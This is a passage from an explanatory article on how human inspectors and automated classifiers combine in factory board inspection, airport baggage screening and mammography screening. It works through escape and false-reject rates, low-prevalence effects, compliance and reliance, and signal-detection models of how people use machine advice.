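Boards that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for the operator, so the calculation may understate how many defects the operator misses in the middle band. If the operator missed more than about a third of the defects there, more defective boards would escape than if the operator worked alone.

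The Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues review, *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022), applied a two-threshold gate to the records of about 114,000 women. The simulated gate found 69.7% of cancers, compared with 70.8% for the radiologists, and cut needless recalls by a quarter and radiologists' reading by 63%. But the radiologists had given their verdicts while reading every mammogram, so the simulation could not test whether they would read differently if they saw only those between the two thresholds.

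### What the gate leaves for people to inspect

Each gate gives the operator a different set of boards:

| Boards the operator sees | Number | Defective | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All boards, with no gate | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Boards left after automatic rejection | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Middle band between two thresholds | 2,760 | 56 | 2% |
| Boards flagged before automatic clearance | 585 | 90 | 15% |

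In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, an expert reviewed 33,819 real security X-rays on which both human inspectors and a contraband-detection model had given verdicts. The expert judged that inspectors should have rejected 26% of all the images, 63% of those the model flagged, and 1.6% of those it cleared.

The counts also show what each gate would have done if the inspectors' verdicts had stayed the same:

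| Arrangement | Escape rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Model alone | 3.9% | 19.7% |
| Automatic clearance | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Automatic rejection | 0% | 22.6% |

The count of zero is hard to believe. If their errors had been independent, the inspectors and the model would have had about 33 misses in common among the images that deserved rejection, yet the expert found none. The expert may have missed them too.

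*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* points out that screeners can clear a nearly empty tray from its general appearance, without much searching. An automatic-clearance gate would probably remove many of these trays, so the remaining images would take more effort to search, on average, as well as being more likely to contain a threat.

### Missing defects because they are rare

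People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew that session was a test, so extra care may explain some of the improvement. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) puts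 the usual prevalence in breast screening at 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or 0.3% to 0.5%, compared with 1% in the tool experiment.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the lower detection to a shift in response tendency. In signal detection terms, the screeners' criterion rises, which should increase misses and reduce false rejects.

On the example line, the shift would do the most harm under automatic rejection, where a rise in the operator's miss rate to 40% would double the escapes. But if d′ stayed the same, the operator would also reject about 39 good boards instead of 188, reducing the line's total false rejects from 683 to about 534. The change would be a poor trade for a plant that uses automatic rejection mainly to prevent escapes, although fewer false rejects might save it money.

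Under automatic clearance, defects are common among the boards the operator sees, so the operator's criterion may shift the other way. If the operator's miss rate fell from 20% to 10% with the same d′, escapes would fall from 28 to about 19 and false rejects would rise from 10 to about 26. The shift would not affect the 10 defective boards that the classifier cleared. With a two-threshold gate, 2% of the boards in the middle band are defective, so the operator's criterion might stay close to what it was without a gate.

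Airports counter the effect with threat image projection, which inserts recorded images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they found them. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that these fake images and covert tests together raise the apparent prevalence to about 2% to 4%. A plant with automatic rejection could do something similar by adding about 200 known defective boards to the 9,415 that its operator inspects, which would bring prevalence to about 2%. It would need a reliable way to remove every one of them afterwards.

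### Explosives alarms at the checkpoint

At airport checkpoints, software marks areas of an X-ray image that may contain explosives. An airport can let a screener decide from the image whether the alarm is correct, which makes the alarm advisory. Or it can send every flagged bag straight to a further search, usually by hand or with a swab for traces of explosives. This is automatic rejection, because the screener looking at the image cannot overrule the alarm.

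*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with unaided screening. Its two experiments used professional screeners from two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with such aids. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well without help, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonators that make a bomb easier to recognize. Screeners with less than a year in the job detected more of both with the software.

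When Hättenschwiler and colleagues compared all three arrangements, sending flagged bags straight to search gave the best detection. It also produced slightly more false alarms, which they judged acceptable in operation, and they recommended that airports consider it in place of on-screen decisions. The result fits the either-rejects rule, because a screener who can overrule an alarm can clear a bag the machine correctly flagged.

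A later experiment makes the size of this loss clearer. Huegli and colleagues had professional screeners look for bombs, guns and knives built into electronic devices. A simulated explosives detector flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images. When the devices lay in separate trays, the screeners rejected only 58% of the bombs that the detector had flagged. When the devices stayed inside bags, they rejected 46%. They also found 40% and 18% of the bombs that the detector had missed. Combining these figures gives the results for on-screen decisions, and also what automatic rejection would have achieved if the screeners had treated unflagged images in the same way:

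| Arrangement | Bombs detected, devices in trays | Bombs detected, devices in bags | False alarms, devices in trays | False alarms, devices in bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 75% | 75% | 9% | 9% |
| Screener decides on alarms | 54% | 39% | 9% | 3% |
| Flagged bags go straight to search | 85% | 80% | 17% | 12% |

When screeners made the decision on screen, they and the detector together found fewer bombs than the detector alone. Automatic rejection would have found far more, but would have required about eight extra searches per 100 harmless bags. The last row is a projection, and the bombs were unusually well hidden, so screeners would probably do better with ordinary ones. Huegli and colleagues nevertheless recommend sending every flagged bag to a further search.

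The extra searches are why some countries have kept on-screen decisions. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) gives detection rates of 75% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 20% for advanced explosives detectors. At a checkpoint that handles 10,000 harmless bags, those false-alarm rates would lead to 600 to 2,000 searches.

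On-screen decisions have another drawback. In that experiment, screeners missed more knives when the software marked a harmless area in a bag that contained a knife elsewhere. If the bag had gone straight to a manual search, an officer would have had a chance to find the knife, provided they searched the whole bag and not just the marked area.

European rules have since moved towards automatic rejection for explosives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), which applied from April 2023, requires airports to resolve explosives alarms on cabin baggage by screening the bag again with an additional method. It makes an exception for alarms from detectors installed before July 2023 and used without software that finds other prohibited items. Screeners may still resolve these alarms using their own judgement, but must use an additional method if they cannot identify an object.

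### Viewing only the images that raise an alarm

The same regulation also allows automatic clearance. A screener must view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment, but an airport with an explosives detection system may instead use software to check each image for prohibited items. Airports call this *alarm-only viewing*, because screeners no longer look at most of the images that raise no alarm. A European checkpoint can therefore combine both gates. An explosives alarm leads to a further search whatever the screener thinks of the image, and a bag that raises no alarm can pass without anyone viewing its image.

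Checked baggage went through this change earlier. US law required explosives detection systems for all checked bags from the end of 2002. Martz and Crawford (2009), in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, describe a process with three levels:

1. A scanner and its detection algorithm examine the bag. If the algorithm finds no threat, the bag goes to the aircraft.
2. If the algorithm raises an alarm, an officer views the image and may clear the bag.
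3. If the officer does not clear it, other officers open the bag or test it for traces of explosives. They call in a disposal team if they cannot clear it either.

A bomb escapes if any one of these levels clears its bag, so adding chances to clear a bag increases escapes. If a second operator with the same error rates could clear boards that the first had rejected, escapes on the circuit-board line would rise from 28 to about 42. Opening a bag is a much more thorough check than looking at its image again, so the increase at an airport should be smaller.

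Martz and Crawford report that the US certification tests measured the machine's detection and false-alarm rates but did not cover the officers at the later levels. The certified detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of bombs the three levels together will catch. Even that limit may be too high in practice, because the test bags excluded fragile, perishable and valuable items and did not represent real luggage. Martz and Crawford also note that a committee studying the systems heard no evidence that detection at airports matched the certification results.

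Bags skip the officer's screen and go directly to the inspection room if they have areas that the X-rays cannot penetrate or if the scanner captures only part of them. The machine in effect has a third result for these bags, "undecided", and the designers chose the more cautious route for them.

False alarms are the main running cost. A committee of the US National Academies reported an official estimate that each percentage point in the false-alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time. The committee also warned that frequent false alarms might make officers less likely to recognise a real threat, because they come to expect a harmless explanation. Real bombs are so rare that even a very good gate leaves officers reviewing almost only harmless bags. In the circuit-board example, a gate raises prevalence to 15%. If one bag in a million contained a bomb,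 a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would raise prevalence among the bags officers review to only about nine in a million. Airports therefore cannot rely on an automatic-clearance gate to remove the low-prevalence effect, and officers would still need fake threats.

Cabin baggage is harder to automate because passengers can reach it during the flight, so the software has to find knives and guns as well as explosives. *Smiths Detection's Next major advance in checkpoint security*, an account by a scanner manufacturer, describes three European standards for such software. Each higher standard requires better detection and fewer random alarms, which send some unflagged bags to an officer. The highest allows alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms. Smiths Detection (2026) announced in April that its software had met the lowest standard, after earlier national approvals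 in the Netherlands and Germany. The company describes the result as "true alarm-only viewing", but by its own account the lowest standard requires more random alarms than the highest. The company also says, without giving figures, that algorithms have outperformed image analysts in trials.

Random alarms do little to catch threats, but they help check how many the gate misses. If the operator on the circuit-board line also inspected a random 10% of the unflagged boards, that would add 942 boards, with an average of one defective board among them. Escapes would fall from 28 to about 27. The random inspections would find about one defect missed by the classifier per 12,500 boards produced, so finding 10 would take about 125,000 boards. Mixing the random boards with the flagged ones would also lower the share of defective boards in the operator's pile from 15% to 6%, and the operator could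 no longer assume that the classifier had flagged every board.

Other countries and manufacturers are moving in the same direction. In *Beyond the Checkpoint*, CATSA, Canada's airport screening authority, reports that it has collected live data at Toronto Pearson to measure how well software detects prohibited items and how often it raises false alarms. Bahic's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* describes a scheme from the manufacturer Nuctech in which software clears most bags, officers view images of a smaller group, and very few bags are searched by hand. It also quotes a Smiths Detection manager who expects scanners that analyse how materials diffract X-rays to cut false alarms by a factor of four to five. The Nuctech and Smiths Detection claims come from the manufacturers, and neither includes an escape rate for the whole process.

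Officers may resist a gate that hides images from them if they know it misses threats. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search simulated subway baggage, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. In one arrangement, the software hid the images it judged safe. Students whose software was right 70% of the time found this unacceptable and said they wanted to check every "safe" image. At that accuracy, about 16% of the hidden images contained a forbidden item. At 90% accuracy, under 5% did, and students rated the arrangement above two others that showed every image. With only six students at each accuracy level, most of the differences in trust were not statistically significant. Zhou also did not compare how many items were missed when the software hid images, so the experiment is evidence only about acceptance.

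### Reviewing machine rejects in factories

Factories have long had people check an inspection machine's rejects to separate real defects from false alarms. On the circuit-board lines that Pfab and Rothering describe, engineers have a reason to set strict limits on the optical system, because the operator at the manual station can reverse a false alarm but never sees a board that the system passes. Strict limits also send many good boards to the manual station.

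Researchers propose adding a learned classifier as another gate, which would clear some of the wrongly flagged boards before they reach the operator. Suppose an optical system flagged the 585 boards in the running example, and the classifier met Pfab and Rothering's targets by clearing 40% of the good boards and at most 1% of the defective ones. It would clear 198 good boards and about 1 defective one. The operator would inspect 386 boards instead of 585, and the share of defective ones would rise from 15% to 23%.

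The extra gate would add fewer escapes than its slip rate suggests, because the operator would have missed a fifth of the defective boards anyway. Clearing one more defective board adds only about 0.7 escapes to the existing 28, while false rejects would fall from about 10 to 6. The higher prevalence of defects might also lead the operator to reject more readily. If that lowered the operator's miss rate from 20% to just 19%, it would more than offset the escapes the gate adds. A plant could check this only by measuring the operator and the classifier together.

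Makers of injectable drugs use machines to look for particles and cracks in vials, and some have people re-inspect the rejects. Inspectors often disagree about faint particles, which makes it difficult to decide what counts as an escape. In *Generalized methodology for evaluation of parenteral inspection procedures*, Knapp and Kushner (1980) proposed having people inspect each test vial many times and using the share of inspections in which they reject it as its rejection probability. Vials with a probability of at least 70% form the "reject zone". Manufacturers can then require a machine to reject at least as many vials in that zone as people do.

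This standard compares the machine with unaided people, so it suits a machine that replaces them. If people can clear vials that the machine rejects, the combined escape rate will be higher than the machine's own. If the machine only just matched human inspectors, the combined process would let more defective vials through than they do alone, unless the manufacturer tightened the machine's threshold.

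### Letting the score decide how many people look

A softer gate leaves every final decision to people and uses the classifier's score only to decide how many of them inspect an item. Suppose a plant has two equally good operators inspect every board and rejects a board if either of them does. It could instead have one operator inspect every board and bring in the other only for the 585 boards that the classifier flags. With independent errors, the results would be:

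| Arrangement | Escapes | False rejects | Human inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators inspect every board | 4 | 392 | 20,000 |
| Two inspect flagged boards, one inspects the rest | 6 | 208 | 10,585 |

The softer gate saves almost half of the inspections and adds only about 2 escapes, because the second operator inspects only the flagged boards, which include most of the defective ones. If the classifier fails to flag a defective board, one person still has a chance to catch it. The softer gate needs more labour than a gate with automatic clearance, which would need only 585 inspections.

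MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial that Gommers and colleagues report, tested this kind of gate on about 106,000 women. The AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The gate reduced readings by 44%, close to the saving in the circuit-board example.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in a control group of almost the same size. In the following two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on interval cancers, but it did not establish that AI-supported reading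 was better.

Most of the fall in the escape rate, from 26.2% to 19.5%, comes from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found, and little from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Randomly chosen groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers at the start, so some of the additional ones may have been slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years, or perhaps ever. Finding such a cancer early lowers the measured escape rate whether or not it helps the woman.

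The allocation of readers alone also cannot explain the gain in detection. The AI system showed radiologists its scores and marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, so it was an adviser as well as a gate. In the circuit-board example, taking the second operator off most boards slightly increases escapes. Similarly, removing second readings could not have helped radiologists find more cancers if they had read as before. They must have read differently, perhaps because of the marks, the scores or the higher prevalence of cancer among mammograms with a score of 10. Separating these explanations would have required another group in which the score set the number of readers but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

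Denmark's Capital Region has used a similar arrangement in routine screening since late 2021. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*. One senior radiologist reads the mammograms with low AI scores, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI system's help. The region at first counted scores up to 5 as low and later raised the limit to 7.

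| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women with a cancer found at screening | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Needless recalls, as a share of women screened | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.5% |

Readings fell by about a third. Unlike in MASAI, needless recalls also fell substantially, perhaps because only one radiologist now decides whether to recall a woman whose mammogram has a low score. False rejects fell in the circuit-board example too, from 392 to 208. But Lauritzen and colleagues compared two successive periods and did not assign women at random, so differences in the women or the radiologists may explain part of the change. The programme's figures are still good evidence about workload and recalls, but its escape rate is unknown because the study did not yet have counts of interval cancers.

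## The classifier as an adviser

A classifier that only advises can change the line's errors only by changing what the operator does, so its own error rates are not enough to predict how many defects will escape.

### Compliance and reliance

An operator can misuse both an alarm and the absence of one. In 2001 Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, proposed measuring the two separately. *Compliance* is how often the operator rejects an item after an alarm, and *reliance* is how often the operator passes an item when there is no alarm. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) treats both as trust expressed in behaviour, as distinct from what people say about a system in a questionnaire.

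To get an escape rate, we need compliance and reliance on defective items alone. Let h be the classifier's hit rate, which is one minus its escape rate. Let C be the operator's compliance on true alarms and R the operator's reliance on defects that the classifier missed. Then:

team hit rate = h·C + (1 − h)(1 − R)

The first term counts defects the classifier flags and the operator rejects, and the second counts defects the classifier misses but the operator finds. The false-reject rate has the same form, with the classifier's false-reject rate in place of h, and compliance and reliance measured on good items.

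The formula only adds up the possible outcomes, so it holds whatever the reasons for the operator's behaviour. Both gates are special cases of it. If the operator rejects every flagged item, C is 1 and the adviser becomes an automatic-rejection gate. If the operator passes every unflagged item, R is 1 and the adviser becomes an automatic-clearance gate. An operator who does both always follows the classifier and so adds nothing to it.

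Huegli and colleagues measured every term in their airport experiment with bombs hidden in electronic devices. For devices in trays, h was 0.75, C was 0.58 and R was 0.60, which gives 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40, the 54% detection reported earlier. For devices in bags, C fell to 0.46 and R rose to 0.82, which gives 39%. Setting C to 1 and leaving R unchanged gives the higher rates projected for automatic rejection.

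In both arrangements, the detector had flagged about two-thirds of the missed bombs, but the screener then cleared them. Neither the detector nor the screener found the rest.

### The contingent-criterion model

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the standard explanation of how people use such advice. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes it in terms of signal detection theory. The classifier gives its verdict first. The operator then examines the item with the same sensitivity as before but a different criterion, and is more willing to reject the item after an alarm and less willing when there is no alarm. This is called the *contingent-criterion model* because the criterion depends on the advice.

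The model also specifies the best criterion. An operator should reject a board if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective board as from a good one, where:

β = (share of such boards that are good ÷ share that are defective) × (cost of a false reject ÷ cost of an escape)

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that an operator working alone should use the overall prevalence in this formula. With a classifier, the operator should use the prevalence among flagged boards after an alarm and among unflagged boards when there is no alarm. The cut-off is then c = ln(β)/d′, as *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* shows for the case where the two errors cost the same.

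On the circuit-board line, the operator working alone has a d′ of 2.90 and a c of 0.61. At a prevalence of 1%, that criterion is the best one for a plant that considers an escape about 17 times as bad as a false reject. Suppose the classifier now advises this operator and the costs stay the same. Among flagged boards, 15% are defective, and the best criterion falls to −0.39. Among unflagged boards, only about 1 in 940 is defective, and the best criterion rises to 1.38. If the two inspectors' evidence is independent, the results are:

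| How the operator uses the advice | Criterion after an alarm | Criterion after silence | Escapes (of 100) | False rejects (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.61 | 0.61 | 20 | 198 |
| Moves the criterion half as far as is best | 0.11 | 0.99 | 11 | 98 |
| Moves it the best distance | −0.39 | 1.38 | 8 | 94 |

An operator who uses the classifier's advice well misses fewer defects and also rejects fewer good boards. Neither of the simple rules for combining two verdicts reduces both errors. The operator can overrule a weak alarm on a board that looks clean and still reject an unflagged board with an obvious crack.

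The example also shows why low compliance is not always a fault. The ideal operator rejects 97% of the flagged defective boards and 15% of the flagged good ones. Because most alarms are false, this amounts to only 27% of all flagged boards. A supervisor who saw only the 27% might conclude that the operator was ignoring the classifier.

Even an operator who uses the classifier's advice perfectly will miss some defects they would have caught alone. Of the 10 defective boards that the classifier misses, the operator would catch 8 working alone, but the ideal operator with advice catches only about 5. When the classifier doesn't flag a board, the ideal operator needs stronger evidence to reject it, which reduces false rejects among the 9,405 good boards but also lets through some of the defective ones. Operators who pass defective boards that the classifier missed may therefore be using its advice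 sensibly.

There is a limit to what a plain alarm can contribute. Meyer and Kuchar, in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), studied that limit, and *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives their approximation for a classifier with the best possible threshold:

best aided d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

Here d′ₕ is the human's sensitivity and d′ₐ is the aid's. For the circuit-board line, the formula gives about 3.8, compared with 2.9 for either alone. This figure is too high if the same boards are hard for both, because the operator's evidence is then weakest on the defects the classifier misses.

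### Overruling true alarms

People begin to disregard true alarms after many false ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In 2020, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested what drives this effect by giving each professional screener one of three simulated explosives detectors. Huegli summarises the results in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for airport-security research.

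| Detector's hit rate | Detector's false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true and depended little on how many bombs the detector found. The detectors in the first and third rows had very different hit rates, but people complied with them almost equally often. The detectors in the first two rows were equally good at telling explosives from harmless items (d′ was about 1.9) and differed only in their thresholds. Raising a threshold can therefore make people comply with the remaining alarms more often, although the detector then flags fewer bombs.

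With the 86% detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which are hard to recognise. They did much better with complete bombs, whose wires and detonators they could see for themselves. They also dismissed most of the false alarms, and the team's false-alarm rate was about the same with all three detectors. As CASRA points out, screeners were not ignoring alarms at random, because they complied more often with true alarms than with false ones.

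In the later experiment with electronic devices, screeners rejected 13% of the harmless items that the detector flagged in trays and 8% of those it flagged in bags. Together with their compliance on true alarms, these rates imply a d′ of about 1.3 for both, but a criterion of 0.46 for trays and 0.75 for bags. The screeners who saw bags, which were the harder images, could tell true alarms from false ones about as well as those who saw trays, but they needed more evidence before rejecting an item.

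That criterion was close to the best one for a screener who considers a missed bomb and a needless search equally bad. Only 12 of the 46 alarms in each condition were true, so even after an alarm the odds were nearly three to one against a bomb. With those odds and a d′ of 1.3, the best criterion for such a screener is about 0.8. If a missed bomb is ten times as bad as a needless search, the best criterion falls to about −0.95, and the screener should reject about 95% of the bags with true alarms and 61% of those with false ones. These figures are approximate because they use rates averaged across screeners. They still suggest that the screeners' mistake was largely in how they weighed the two errors, which an airport can change by instruction.

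CASRA recommends that airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag to a further search if fewer than half of the detector's alarms are true. This instruction turns the detector from an adviser into an automatic-rejection gate for explosives, while screeners still look for other weapons and for bombs the detector misses.

Designers of alarm systems usually accept many false alarms in order to miss few targets. But according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an alarm system may outperform the person alone only if the system's false-alarm rate is fairly low. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, however, Bartlett (2018) varied the bias of a 95%-accurate aid in a simulated baggage task and found no evidence that its false alarms impaired people's performance more than its misses did. This may be because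 such an accurate aid gives so few false alarms that people never learn to discount its alarms.

### Passing what the classifier missed

The opposite failure is passing a defective item because the classifier raised no alarm. Psychologists call this an *omission error*. It is a form of *automation bias*, the habit of letting a machine's advice replace one's own judgement.

In the experiment with electronic devices, screeners passed most of the bombs that the detector missed, but trusting the detector when it raised no alarm was still reasonable. Only four of the 338 unflagged images in each condition contained a bomb, so a screener who trusted the detector on those images would be right about bombs 99% of the time. Huegli and colleagues therefore describe the screeners' heavy reliance on the detector as apparently rational, although it led them to miss bombs. When images were harder, screeners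 were more likely to accept the absence of an alarm and less likely to act on an alarm. We would expect both changes if screeners who were unsure what they saw went with the more likely outcome, because a bag was probably harmless even after an alarm.

Screeners' ratings of their trust in the detector did not correlate significantly with either compliance or reliance. To find out whether its operators depend too much on a classifier, a plant would have to test them with boards whose true condition it knows, rather than ask them.

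A small controlled study shows how differently individual experts can react to wrong advice. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, gave three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. The radiologists read them once with boxes around suspicious areas and again, at least two weeks later, without boxes. They believed the boxes came from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, both on images with lesions and on images without, but the researchers had arranged the boxes to give those rates. The researchers boxed 96 lesions correctly, left 12 unmarked, and misplaced the box for the other 12. They also put a false box on 12 of the 60 images without a lesion.

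The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly boxed lesions found (of 96), without boxes | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| The same lesions, with boxes | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| Other lesions found (of 24), without boxes | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| The same lesions, with boxes or silence misleading the reader | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| False alarms (of 60), without boxes | 3 | 22 | 2 |
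| False alarms, with boxes | 14 | 11 | 8 |

With the boxes, the second radiologist found 16 more of the correctly boxed lesions and 14 fewer of the others. Total detection hardly changed, from 95 lesions to 97, so a trial that reported only the total would have made the aid look harmless. The radiologist also raised 11 false alarms with the boxes. A reader who copied the boxes would have found 96 lesions and raised 12 false alarms, so a plant or hospital would have gained little by adding this radiologist's review to the classifier's output.

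The wrong advice did not have this effect on the other two radiologists, who found slightly more of the unboxed and wrongly boxed lesions than they did without advice. They also raised more false alarms, but mostly on images with no box. Perhaps the warning that the system missed a fifth of lesions made them more suspicious. The order of the sessions could also explain the result, because every radiologist read with boxes first. With three readers and a fixed order, the study cannot show how common the second radiologist's behaviour is, but it is good evidence that some readers behave this way and that an average across readers can hide it.

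### Comparisons with the statistical optimum

The contingent-criterion model is a standard for judging real people's performance. Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 volunteers to decide whether images of blue and orange dots contained more of one colour. The volunteers worked partly alone and partly with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The experimenters told them the aid's accuracy and gave them feedback after every image.

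With orange as the target, people working alone had a hit rate of about 82% and a false-alarm rate of about 14%. When they used the aid, these became roughly 90% and 9%. The aid alone would have achieved 93% and 7%, so the volunteers would have done better by always accepting its answer.

Bartlett and McCarley then calculated the d′ that each volunteer would have reached under several rules for using the advice. Combining all three experiments, they found these average differences:

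| Rule for using the advice | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weigh the aid's evidence and one's own in the best proportion | 1.00 |
| Use the best criterion after each kind of advice | 0.69 |
| Report a target if either reports one (either-rejects) | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is more accurate | 0.29 |
| Follow the aid's verdict 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

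People did better than chance but made much less use of a plain verdict than they could have. They moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, to about −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, when the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. A scoring system that rewarded correct answers produced no clear improvement. On the circuit-board line, an operator who likewise moved the criterion only half as far as is best would let 11 defects escape instead of 8.

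The data would fit equally well if each volunteer had a fixed probability of giving way to the aid in a disagreement, however clear the image was. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the half-hearted criterion shift, mainly because the alternative fits only if people's rates of giving way are spread evenly between never and always. In inspection, an operator who shifts a criterion overrules the classifier when the evidence against it is strong, and so has a good chance of correcting its worst errors, whereas an operator who gives way at random overrules good and bad advice alike.

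Participants did worse in a task closer to real inspection. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), they looked for knives in X-ray images with the help of a 93%-accurate aid. They performed most like people who settle disagreements with the aid by tossing a coin. Their performance was similar when the researchers changed how common the knives were and how certain participants were of what to look for.

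Better advice does not solve this problem. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people used aids of varying reliability on tasks of varying difficulty. Their performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when advice is most useful. Bartlett also found that people came closer to the optimum with less reliable aids. The best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, which people who underuse advice already come close to doing. A plant that buys a better classifier to advise its operators should therefore expect less than the full improvement.

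Individual results again varied widely around the average. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* tested face matching with a simulated recognition system that was right 95% of the time. On average, participants with the system's help did no better than the system alone, but 74 of them, a little under half, equalled or beat it, and 15 made no errors. Those who reached 95% had also been more accurate without help (86%, compared with 79% for the rest). Some who scored exactly 95% corrected both of the system's errors but also overruled it twice when it was right.

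### Plain alarms, graded alarms and marks

A plain alarm discards information, since a board whose score barely exceeds the threshold triggers the same alarm as one with a very high score. Showing the score, or several levels of alarm, should help the operator decide which alarms to overrule. On the circuit-board line, an operator who optimally combined the classifier's score with their own evidence could reach a d′ of about 4.1, compared with 3.8 for a plain alarm.

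People seldom get this bonus. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, the aid showed a number for the strength of its evidence along with its verdict, but volunteers improved no more with the number than without it. Bartlett then tried five formats, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used all of them inefficiently. Bartlett and McCarley cite several earlier studies that found that graded advice improved performance, including one with four levels of alarm, and others that found no benefit.

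Graded advice may make people worse at detection. In the subway-baggage experiment, Zhou compared a two-level alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") with a four-level one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. With the two-level alarm, the students' d′ was higher than the software's by about 70% when the software was 70% accurate, by 41% at 80% and by 11% at 90%. With the four-level alarm and 90% accuracy, their d′ was 1.87, lower than the software's 2.56 and slightly lower than the value of about 2 that Zhou estimates for unaided students.

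The extra levels cannot have made the advice less informative, because at 90% accuracy anyone who read "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had exactly the two-level alarm. The students must have used the uncertain messages badly, and Zhou suggests that these messages caused stress and confusion. Only about 16 images in 100 carried such a message, so doubts about those images may also have made the students less sure of the others. The difference between the two alarms was statistically significant, but it comes from six students at that level of accuracy and should be repeated with professional inspectors before anyone designs a checkpoint around it. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate software, where the students rated them highly, but at 70% and 80% accuracy the two formats did not differ significantly in detection.

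Advice can also differ in whether it shows where the suspected defect is. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, compared frames around the suspected weapon with a cue that applied to the whole bag. In their study of 140 participants, frames led to clearly better detection and faster responses. Letting participants choose the kind of cue brought no benefit. The advantage of frames makes sense if search is the weakest step of an inspection, because a whole-image cue leaves the operator to do all the searching.

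A mark in the wrong place is dangerous because it draws the eye away from the real target, as it did for the airport screeners who missed more knives. Huegli and colleagues also cite a study in which students searching for knives benefited from correct marks but missed most of the knives when the mark was elsewhere. A whole-bag cue would at least have correctly indicated that the bag contained a target.

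### Advice during the search or after it

Software can show its marks from the start or wait until the inspector has searched the image. Matsumoto and colleagues note that waiting preserves the radiologist's usual search, while showing marks from the start may change it. Their eye-tracking data show such a change for correctly boxed lesions. With boxes, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. They seem to have found the marked lesion quickly and then checked the rest of the image thoroughly.

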